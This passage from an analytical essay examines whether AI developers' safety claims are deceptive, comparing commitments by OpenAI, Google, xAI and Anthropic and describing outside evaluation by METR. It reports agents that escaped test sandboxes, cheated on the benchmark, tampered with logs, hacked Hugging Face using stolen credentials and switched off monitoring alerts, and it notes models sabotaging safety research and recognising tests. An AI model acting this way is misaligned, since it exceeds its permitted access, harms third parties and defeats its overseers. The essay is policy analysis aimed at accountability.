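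The evidence that outside checks help is mostly indirect. King and Lenox studied a programme without them and contrasted it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The government's nuclear regulator backed the institute. The institute twice gave the regulator its own assessments of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. But nuclear companies were also fewer and faced less competition, so checks and penalties may not explain the whole difference.

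Companies in Responsible Care must now have third parties audit how they carry out its requirements, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview*. King argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes often combine such checks with the threat of regulation or pressure from campaigners. King and Lenox's figures end in 1996, before the programme required audits, so they cannot show whether audits made members cleaner.

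The case of Pakistan suggests that who does the vouching also matters. Parents who got their news from religious leaders had little reason to believe a government official who said the next vaccinator was honest. A local cleric could be more persuasive, even though he had inspected nothing. A thorough audit might likewise fail to restore trust if the people it is meant to reassure think the auditor is on the company's side.

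Penalties seem more useful for preventing deception than for repairing trust afterwards. Pakistan sentenced Afridi to 33 years in prison for conspiring against the state, but this punished him for helping a foreign power and gave parents no information about the next vaccinator. A threat to expel members or report them to a regulator gives them a reason to keep their promises before anyone is harmed. Tirole's model of the firm that dismisses cheats leads to the same conclusion, and the contrast between the chemical and nuclear industries is consistent with it, though two industries are a small sample.

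Someone also has to pay for the checks, and the chemical industry shows why companies may not want to. Lenox's *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, which follows chemical companies over ten years, found evidence that they took part in self-regulation to maintain a benefit to the whole industry, not to gain an advantage reserved for members. Taking part can be worthwhile for a large, well-known company, but a small one may do better by staying out and sharing the benefit. King argues in the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* that outsiders must reward effective programmes and punish ineffective ones, which they can do only if they can tell the two apart.

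## What counts as deceptive safety signalling

It is often hard to say whether an AI developer has been dishonest. In 2025 and 2026, critics accused four of the largest AI developers of ignoring, stretching or dropping their own safety commitments. Some of these accusations would not show deception even if they were entirely true. Breaking a promise is different from lying about a test result, and each gives outsiders a different reason for distrust.

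### Four conditions

The elements of perfidy adapt fairly easily to companies. A developer engages in deceptive safety signalling if it meets four conditions:

1. It gives a safety signal that invites outsiders to rely on it.
2. The signal is false or misleading at the time.
3. The developer knows this and wants outsiders to rely on the signal anyway.
4. The developer gains from their reliance, or stands to gain.

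The first condition excludes slogans, such as a developer telling the public that it takes safety seriously, because a slogan gives nobody anything to act on. But if the developer reports that its model failed to help testers build a weapon, a hospital may buy the model and a regulator may decide not to restrict it.

A signal can mislead even if every word of it is true. If a developer runs ten tests on a model and publishes only the seven it passed, the published results are true, but readers will think the model is safer than the developer knows it to be.

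Knowledge is the hardest condition to prove. A soldier who raises a white flag knows whether he means to give up, but in a company, a press officer may sincerely write that staff monitor every test while an engineer knows that nobody has turned the monitoring on. A sensible rule is to treat the company as knowing whatever the people who approved the statement knew or deliberately avoided finding out, so that it can't protect itself by keeping its spokespeople ignorant.

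The fourth condition, that the developer stood to gain, replaces the death, injury or capture that Article 37 requires. The gain might be a sale, a government contract or a less strict law. The developer need not have obtained it, because people who discover a trick lose trust even if the trick failed. Corn gives the same reason for punishing attempted perfidy.

California's SB 53 covers more than this definition. Its good-faith exception applies only to reasonable statements, so a developer that sincerely makes an unreasonable claim could break the law without intending to deceive anyone. This definition excludes such carelessness because outsiders can learn more from a lie about how far to believe the developer next time, and because treating every careless sentence as fraud would encourage companies to publish less. There is still a case for calling carelessness deceptive, since customers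 who rely on the claim suffer the same harm.

### Five things that look like deception

Suppose a developer promises that outside testers will examine every new model before release. It then releases a model that no outsider has fully examined, or hides part of what the testers found. Whether it has deceived anyone depends on the details.

| What happened | Type | When it would be deceptive |
|---|---|---|
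| The developer meant to arrange the tests, ran out of time and released the model anyway | Broken promise | It never meant to keep the promise, or still claims to be keeping it |
| It announced before the release that it would no longer wait for outside testers | Openly withdrawn promise | It had called the promise permanent while planning to drop it |
| It argued that the model was only an update, so the promise about "every new model" did not apply | Ambiguous promise | It chose the wording because readers would take it the other way |
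| The testers found four small problems and a serious one, and it published only the small ones | Selective reporting | It knew that readers would think the list was complete |
| It believed that testers had examined the model, but they had received an older version by mistake | Honest error | It discovered the mistake and kept quiet |

Several of these can later become deceptive through silence. A promise on a company's website works as a continuing claim about what the company does. If the company has stopped keeping the promise and knows that customers still believe it, it misleads them for as long as it leaves the promise up.

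Broken promises and false reports also damage different kinds of trust. Customers who see a developer break a promise have reason to doubt what it says about the future, but they can still use its published test results. If they learn that it invented a test result, they can no longer rely on either. A shared verification regime consists largely of reports about what developers have already done, so false reports threaten it more directly than broken promises do.

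### Two disputes about OpenAI's rules

Most of the public accusations come from the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog that tracks how AI companies change and break their safety policies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the project's findings on OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. Because the project is the accuser, its account needs to be compared with what the companies say.

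In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, which it had used since 2023 to manage safety. OpenAI's rules called for special safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without those safeguards.

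OpenAI replied that the project had misread the rule, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026). It said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. OpenAI conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, relying instead on tests it thought could serve as proxies.

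Several critics rejected this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the rule did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that the AI commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of autonomous work. It argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release rather than in the accompanying report.

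OpenAI either broke its promise, as the critics say, or made an ambiguous one, if its own reading is plausible. The case for deception is weak because OpenAI published its interpretation, and its doubts about measuring autonomy, when it released the model. A company trying to hide a missing safeguard would be unlikely to explain why it was missing. The report's arrangement counts slightly against OpenAI, because someone who read only the introduction would have come away with the wrong idea. Gallagher points out that OpenAI wrote there that it was activating the associated safeguards, and acknowledged only on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

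The second dispute concerns missing information. In May 2026, OpenAI published another document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to satisfy SB 53. In it, the company committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, with particular precautions required at each tier. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models.

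OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices matched specific regulations. It had tested the models under the Preparedness Framework and given Astra the highest possible rating for cyber risk, so it was not presenting the model as harmless. But according to the Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss of control, so the public had no rating for the danger that OpenAI's agents had demonstrated in July.

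This looks like a broken promise. Leaving a blank is a poor way to deceive people, because anyone who compares the framework with the system card can see the omission. OpenAI's statement that it complied with the law matters more for the definition, because the statement is itself a safety signal and SB 53 forbids large developers from misleading people about compliance. The statement was deceptive if the people who approved it believed that OpenAI was breaking the law, but nobody has published evidence that they did.

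### Google's evaluations and xAI's limit

On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had promised in its safety framework to run new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and this increase seems large enough to qualify.

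When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro model, so the existing evaluations applied. After a further question, Google said it had also run additional evaluations and found the model safe to release. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along, and that for seven days people had used a new frontier model while Google referred them to tests of its predecessor.

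The charge against Google is closer to deception than either OpenAI dispute, because the spokesperson made a specific statement that was either true or false. If the new Deep Think ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the spokesperson's first answer was false. The timing of the two releases and the jump in performance are evidence that it did, but not proof. Companies can also raise a model's score by letting it work longer on each problem. Even if the answer was false, the spokesperson may have been repeating a colleague's mistake. Google could settle whether the answer was false by saying which model Deep Think used and publishing the dates of its additional evaluations.

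xAI made the most precise commitment of the four companies. In August 2025, it published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of how often models lie under pressure. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI did not dispute the number. It said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

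Gallagher answers that loss of control may be a greater danger with coding models, since they often act on their own. That is a good argument about where the limit should apply, but it does not show that xAI lied. On the available facts, xAI either broke its promise or failed to mention an exception to it.

xAI may well have already tested the model it released a week after publishing the limit. If the people who approved the framework knew that this model would exceed the limit, and had already decided to release it, they let readers misunderstand the rule. That would probably meet the definition, since xAI stood to gain from looking stricter than it was. But the argument depends on when xAI ran the test and who saw the result, and neither is public. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit.

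### Anthropic's change of policy

In Gallagher's view, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the strongest safety commitment any leading developer had made. It consisted largely of promises to put specified protections in place, or pause, if a model reached a certain level of ability. In February 2026, Anthropic published a third version that dropped the central promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

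Two of the company's leaders explained the change. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said that policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

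Anthropic withdrew the promise openly in February, so doing so was not deceptive safety signalling. People who had relied on the promise, such as employees who joined the company because of it, could still feel badly let down. The promise would have been deceptive from the start only if Anthropic had never meant to keep it. In July 2024, the policy analysts Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They were right about the central promise, but a correct prediction by outsiders is not evidence of what Anthropic intended.

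Karnofsky's remark matters more for the study of deception than the withdrawal does. A promise to pause is hard to keep once a model crosses the threshold, and a developer can avoid pausing by reporting that the model has not crossed it. Stricter promises therefore create a stronger temptation to report false test results. When Anthropic dropped its promise, it removed some of that temptation, but also the protection the promise was meant to provide.

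The Midas Project makes a separate charge about SB 53. Anthropic had endorsed the bill, suggesting that it would make every company explain how it assesses and reduces risks. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding precautions for them. The law therefore held Anthropic to the vague policy, while Anthropic could still change the detailed one at will. Gallagher gives no reply from Anthropic on this point.

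The arrangement could mislead a reader who assumes that the law holds Anthropic to its better-known policy. But both documents are public, and Gallagher cites no statement by Anthropic that the detailed one was legally binding. Gallagher accuses Anthropic of promising too little, which is a serious criticism of a company that had supported the law, but does not accuse it of lying.

### Why vague promises are hard to break

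SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria in 2025. The criteria came from established practice in industries where failures can kill people, and covered how each company identifies, measures and reduces risks and who is responsible for doing so. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Most companies had not set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or named the level of AI ability at which they would pause development.

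A low score makes a company's dishonesty harder to establish, though it isn't evidence that the company is dishonest. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that lies in more than 50% of tests, while a second promises to release only models with "acceptable" risks. Both then release models that lie in 72% of tests. The first developer has clearly exceeded its limit. The second can say that it considers 72% acceptable, and a critic would have to show that it privately thought otherwise. xAI was easy to accuse partly because it had published a number.

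This gives developers a reason to write vaguely, even if they do not plan to deceive anyone. It also limits what an auditor can do. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its thinner framework, because Anthropic had made that framework easy to follow. Financial auditors have an advantage because American companies do not write their own accounting rules. A separate board, supervised by a federal regulator, defines terms such as revenue, so a company that reports false revenue cannot defend itself by saying it uses the word differently.

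Vagueness can also be honest. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks SB 53 may be right to leave the details to companies, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to define the best standards. A developer that does not yet know how to measure loss of control would mislead people by publishing a precise threshold for it. Broad wording is deceptive when the developer uses it to suggest a level of control it doesn't have, instead of admitting that it cannot measure the risk.

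### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its unreleased models could hack. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks without human direction, and put each one in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it from reaching outside computers.

METR, a non-profit testing group, sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra to investigate what happened, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents used an unauthorised message board to plan an attack. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, they had developed a way to cheat on any part of the test, ExploitGym. They then spent days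 trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with its logs.

According to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, the agents also broke out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then moved through OpenAI's research network to a computer connected to the internet. OpenAI said the agents reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test. They broke into it using stolen credentials. About 700 agents took part, as Lecher reported in *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026).

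Hugging Face was the first to make the attack public, in a 16 July blog post that described tens of thousands of automated actions (Fortune, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, 2026). OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

A developer engages in deceptive safety signalling only if it tells the public that its sandboxes are secure while knowing that they are unreliable. California accuses OpenAI of something close to this. The agents' cheating is a separate matter, because an agent that tampers with a log misleads its own developer.

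### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He makes the allegations in his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* "on information and belief", which means that the state believes them to be true but does not vouch for them from direct knowledge, and it still has to prove them.

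Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave users and the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in sandboxes secure enough to stop them escaping and causing damage. He says OpenAI broke its own internal policies, deliberately removed or left out safeguards during experiments, and pressed ahead despite evidence that its defences were too weak for the models it was building. He also says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources.

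Much depends on whether OpenAI's staff ignored the signs that agents were escaping or missed them. If they noticed the signs and ignored them, the company may have known that its assurances were false while it was still giving them. If they missed the signs, the monitoring was poor and the assurances were wrong, but those who gave them may have believed them. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. That is embarrassing for a company that had promised close monitoring, but it is also some evidence that the company did not know its assurances were false.

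Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes his argument that the Hugging Face attack was therefore one of many incidents and the predictable result of a culture that put growth before safety. Other incidents included attacks on code databases, reference websites and foreign governments' health databases. In another, agents gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems.

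The number of incidents alone does not show what OpenAI knew before July. In its opening summary, the state does not date the 80 incidents, but says that OpenAI and others identified similar attacks after the one on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had recorded 30 of the incidents by June while still telling customers that its sandboxes were secure, the case for deception would be strong. If it discovered all 80 when it searched its records in August, they would show how badly its monitoring had failed, but not that anyone had lied.

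The same caution applies to two later disclosures that Bonta cites. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that in early October OpenAI revealed that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. About a month later, OpenAI published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both disclosures cast doubt on earlier promises of close oversight, but they also show that OpenAI was by then publishing unflattering facts about itself.

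Bonta says the company has not published enough, and he accuses it of obstructing his investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. According to the complaint, the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, it could be selective reporting, though a company may also withhold material because its lawyers dispute the demand. Withholding records from an investigator also differs from falsely assuring the public, because the investigator knows that something is missing.

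#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. In a fuller version of the statement, reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing similar behaviour. In August, it had also promised more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its models' written reasoning.

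Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also supports the claim that the problem is common to the industry. It reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments. That makes the escape easier to excuse, but it does not answer the charge of deception, because Bonta also objects to what OpenAI told people about its safeguards. If no lab can guarantee containment, an assurance of secure containment needs more justification. OpenAI would have a better defence if it showed that its earlier statements described real precautions, admitted their limits, or reflected what it believed at the time.

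OpenAI's openness since July counts in its favour, but it concerns a later period. The independent investigators spent six days at the company's offices, and they say OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where their report notes it. But they studied how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, so their findings cannot settle what executives believed when they described the company's safeguards.

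#### What a ruling could establish

Bonta sued under California's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it operates, give up profits from the practices and restore money that people lost. He also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The total depends on how the court counts violations. A defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control, or $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million Californians who had received a misleading assurance.

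The state could win without establishing deceptive safety signalling. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a practice can count as fraudulent if it is likely to mislead the public, even if the business did not intend to deceive. The state could also win on public nuisance by showing that the tests endangered people, regardless of what OpenAI had said about them. Bonta accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing and testing dangerous models without proper safeguards. He also accuses it of misleading the public, but he does not apply "knowingly" to that accusation. To establish deceptive signalling, a court would still have to find that the people who approved OpenAI's assurances knew about the missing safeguards.

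The case is at an early stage. No court had ruled on Bonta's accusations by 23 November, when The Jerusalem Post's *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures* carried a Reuters report that he had repeated them in a newsletter.

### Which cases meet the definition

On the public evidence, none of these cases meets all four conditions. The first and last are usually met, since developers publish these signals for others to rely on and have a commercial interest in being believed. The cases differ mainly in whether the signal was false and whether the developer knew it was.

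| Case | Was the signal false or misleading? | Did the developer know? | Best description for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Disputed | No evidence of concealment; OpenAI published its reading of the rule | Ambiguous promise, possibly a broken one |
| OpenAI's missing risk tiers | The reports were incomplete | No evidence that it thought it was breaking the law | Broken promise, on the Midas Project's account |
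| Google's answer about Deep Think | Possibly false | Unknown | Unresolved statement of fact |
| xAI's 50% limit | Misleading if xAI had already planned an exception | Unknown, though the timing is suspicious | Broken or ambiguous promise |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | No evidence that it was insincere when made | Not applicable | Openly withdrawn promise |
| OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and sandboxes | Alleged, and the July attack makes it plausible | Inferred by the state, denied in effect by OpenAI | Deception if a court confirms both |

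OpenAI's assurances about its test environments are the most serious candidate for deceptive safety signalling. Outsiders could not inspect those environments, the attack gives good reason to think the assurances were wrong, and the state has alleged specific warning signs. Google's answer would be easier to check, because it depends on which model the company was running on a particular date.

The lawsuit may also produce a different kind of evidence from the other cases. The Midas Project mostly compares documents that companies have published, which is a good way to find broken promises but can rarely show what anyone inside a company knew. A court can order OpenAI to hand over internal messages, incident logs and drafts of its public statements. Without records like these, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company lied carefully or was honest but careless, so the lack of proven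 cases is weak evidence that developers have been honest.

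## What shared verification takes on trust, and whether distrust has spread

Regulators, customers and rival companies usually cannot wait for a lawsuit to bring out a developer's records, so they rely on somebody having checked its safety claims. What the checker still has to take on trust depends on their access to the developer's models and records.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 is a useful example because several outsiders have examined it. Anthropic concluded that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. The report covered misalignment, where models act against their makers' intentions, and automated research, where models speed up the development of their successors.

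### Taking the company's word

Readers of a self-report have to trust that the company measured the right things, reasoned well and published whatever mattered. A company can fall short on any of these without lying. METR, the non-profit whose staff helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, reviewed what Anthropic wrote about automated research in its previous Risk Report, from February 2026. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use, which METR thought was weak evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

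In August, the public and private versions of the report differed in tone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described a large gain in research speed from AI, but less than a doubling. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

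The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it is hard to call false. But people who read only that sentence would probably have imagined a wider margin than Anthropic did. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. It also thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

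Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the other half of the claim for METR and also concluded that the risk was low. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, that they based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk.

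If good safeguards keep the risk low, a more capable model may be safe too, but if the risk is low because the models are limited, the claim is no longer reassuring once they improve.

The private report also contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought models were more likely to sabotage safety research in two particular ways than the public material suggested, and that the monitoring was weaker than it suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items.

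Anthropic could have vetoed this review or cut any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no cuts and that they did not change their conclusions. Readers know this only because Anthropic let the review appear. If a developer vetoed a damning review, outsiders could not distinguish it from a developer that had never asked for one.

### Testing a model that the company supplies

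An outside tester can try the model directly instead of relying on the company's arguments, but must still trust that the company has supplied the same model the public will use.

In April 2025, Meta submitted a version of its new Llama 4 Maverick model to LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The model immediately ranked second. Meta had adjusted that version to give answers people would like, but it released a different version. When LMArena later ranked the released version, it came 32nd.

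Meta had partly disclosed the difference by attributing the score to an "experimental chat version" in its announcement. LMArena responded that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from developers, and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It then updated its policies for every developer on the site.

The ranking measured popularity, not safety, but a developer could do the same with a safety test by submitting a cautious version of a model and selling a more obliging one. People discovered the difference in Meta's case partly because anyone could download and try the released model. Most leading models run only on their developers' servers, so outsiders cannot easily tell which version they are using. This was the central issue in the dispute over Google's Deep Think.

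A tester with access to the model file could record its digital fingerprint and later check whether the file in use matches. Even if it does, the test result might not apply to the product. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, points out in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that an agent consists of a model and the software around it. Better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so someone who tests only the model may underestimate the agent. The second *International AI Safety Report* also found that models increasingly recognise tests.

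These doubts add up. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the tester has the right model, a 95% chance that the surrounding software makes no important difference, and a 90% chance that the model behaves normally during the test. If the three are independent, there is about an 81% chance that the result applies to the real product, even if the tester makes no mistakes.

Developers also influence which models outsiders test. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports since March 2023. METR produced twelve in partnership with a developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It produced the other three without the developer's involvement, on models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish their model files. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

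### An evaluator inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic gave a team from METR "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff have company computers, desks and roughly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can watch how Anthropic trains its models and runs its safeguards, instead of waiting for a finished model.

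Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models. It says it withholds the design because evaluators also work with other developers and could leak it by accident, and because it usually has little bearing on risk. When the design does matter, staff can share it with explicit approval. Anthropic encourages employees to speak to the six as they would to a colleague working on alignment. METR has to keep the team's work separate from its other staff.

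The arrangement also changes who controls publication. 春夏冬 describes three levels of access that Anthropic offers to evaluators:

- At the lowest level, Anthropic chooses what evaluators see and has to approve what they publish.
- At the middle level, evaluators see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require them to remove information in certain categories, and they can say publicly whether they thought this was justified.
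- At the highest level, which only METR has reached, evaluators have the same right to publish and see nearly everything a colleague would.

Anthropic therefore cannot stop METR from publishing a critical finding, but it does decide whether a piece of evidence falls into one of the agreed categories. If Anthropic stretched a category to hide something embarrassing, readers would have to rely on METR to notice and object.

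The six evaluators can ask for any record they know about, but they still depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them about the rest. Having a desk in the building helps, because a colleague who worries about a safeguard will probably mention it over lunch, but a manager who wants to conceal a problem can avoid mentioning it.

#### What readers got from an inside check

A large assessment that METR published in November shows what the public can gain from this kind of access. METR began the work on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

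METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to describe which important evidence was missing. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

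The missing evidence matters because the answer depends on assumptions that experts could reasonably dispute. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a speed-up of 1.9, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Outsiders with the full data might be able to narrow the range.

METR also took some things on trust. It worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, although METR got more access than it had expected. An inside evaluator can therefore catch a company that publishes something different from what it privately believes, as with the factor of 2, but may miss an error that appears throughout the company's records.

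#### Is METR independent enough?

Some critics think these checks are worth very little. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone they had to audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

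METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that this affected how it ran a pilot assessment. It gave participants a "silent exit option", and it objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons. Letting companies leave without public disclosure makes it easier for a nervous company to join, but it can distort what the public sees. If six companies took part and two left after bad results, readers would see only the four reassuring results.

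But METR has repeatedly criticized Anthropic's work in public. It rejected the reasoning in the February report and questioned the wording of the August one. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. An evaluator that only wanted to please the company would not have done this. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger, because METR can publish a warning but cannot make Anthropic act on it.

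Financial dependence may become a bigger problem with other evaluators. Anthropic says an evaluator should not own shares in the company it assesses or depend on it financially. But Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture directly for similar work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or from governments, but 春夏冬 reports that neither kind of funding exists yet. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators who work inside companies.

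### What a legal audit would add

A legal audit is a check required by law, in which the auditor has a right to see the records and anyone who lies to the auditor faces penalties. AI developers face only parts of this so far. The European Commission can demand information and access to models, but California's lawmakers removed the audit requirement from SB 53, and the auditors under the White House Accord will work under a voluntary agreement.

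An exchange of letters shows what a right to records would change. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's November assessment. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White wrote that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

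The same day, Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material, but does not prevent Anthropic from showing it privately to a committee of Parliament. Anthropic says its worry is about rival developers, which MPs are not. Each extra reader makes a leak more likely, but the same is true when tax inspectors and bank examiners see confidential records. An auditor with a legal right to the evidence would not have to argue for access each time.

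Even with a legal right, auditors cannot read records that nobody kept. If OpenAI is correct that it learned about the July attack from Hugging Face, an auditor who read OpenAI's list of known incidents the day before Hugging Face told it would have found nothing about the attack. An audit also would not make up for an undemanding safety framework. Solaiman adds that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes it hard to compare different companies' results.

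Sharing an evaluator means developers don't have to earn trust separately, but one developer's deception can then cast doubt on the others. If METR declared a company's safeguards sound and they turned out to be fake, people would reasonably doubt its assessments of other companies, even honest ones, because the evaluators might have made the same mistake there. Something milder happened at LMArena, where one developer exploited a gap in the rules and the operator changed them for every developer. The ranking survived, and developers kept submitting models and advertising their scores.

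### Three reasons to turn against a whole industry

Outsiders can lose confidence in several developers at once without believing that any of them has lied. Deception, accidents and competitive pressure each suggest something different about the other companies, so separating them helps show whether deception has spread distrust.

| What one developer does | What outsiders may infer about the others | What would reassure them |
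|---|---|---|
| It gives a false safety signal | They may be lying too | Someone checks whether their claims are true |
| It sincerely believes in its safeguards, but its agents escape | Their safeguards may fail in the same way | Someone shows that their safeguards work |
| It drops a costly promise to keep up with rivals | They may soon drop theirs | A rule binds every developer at the same time |

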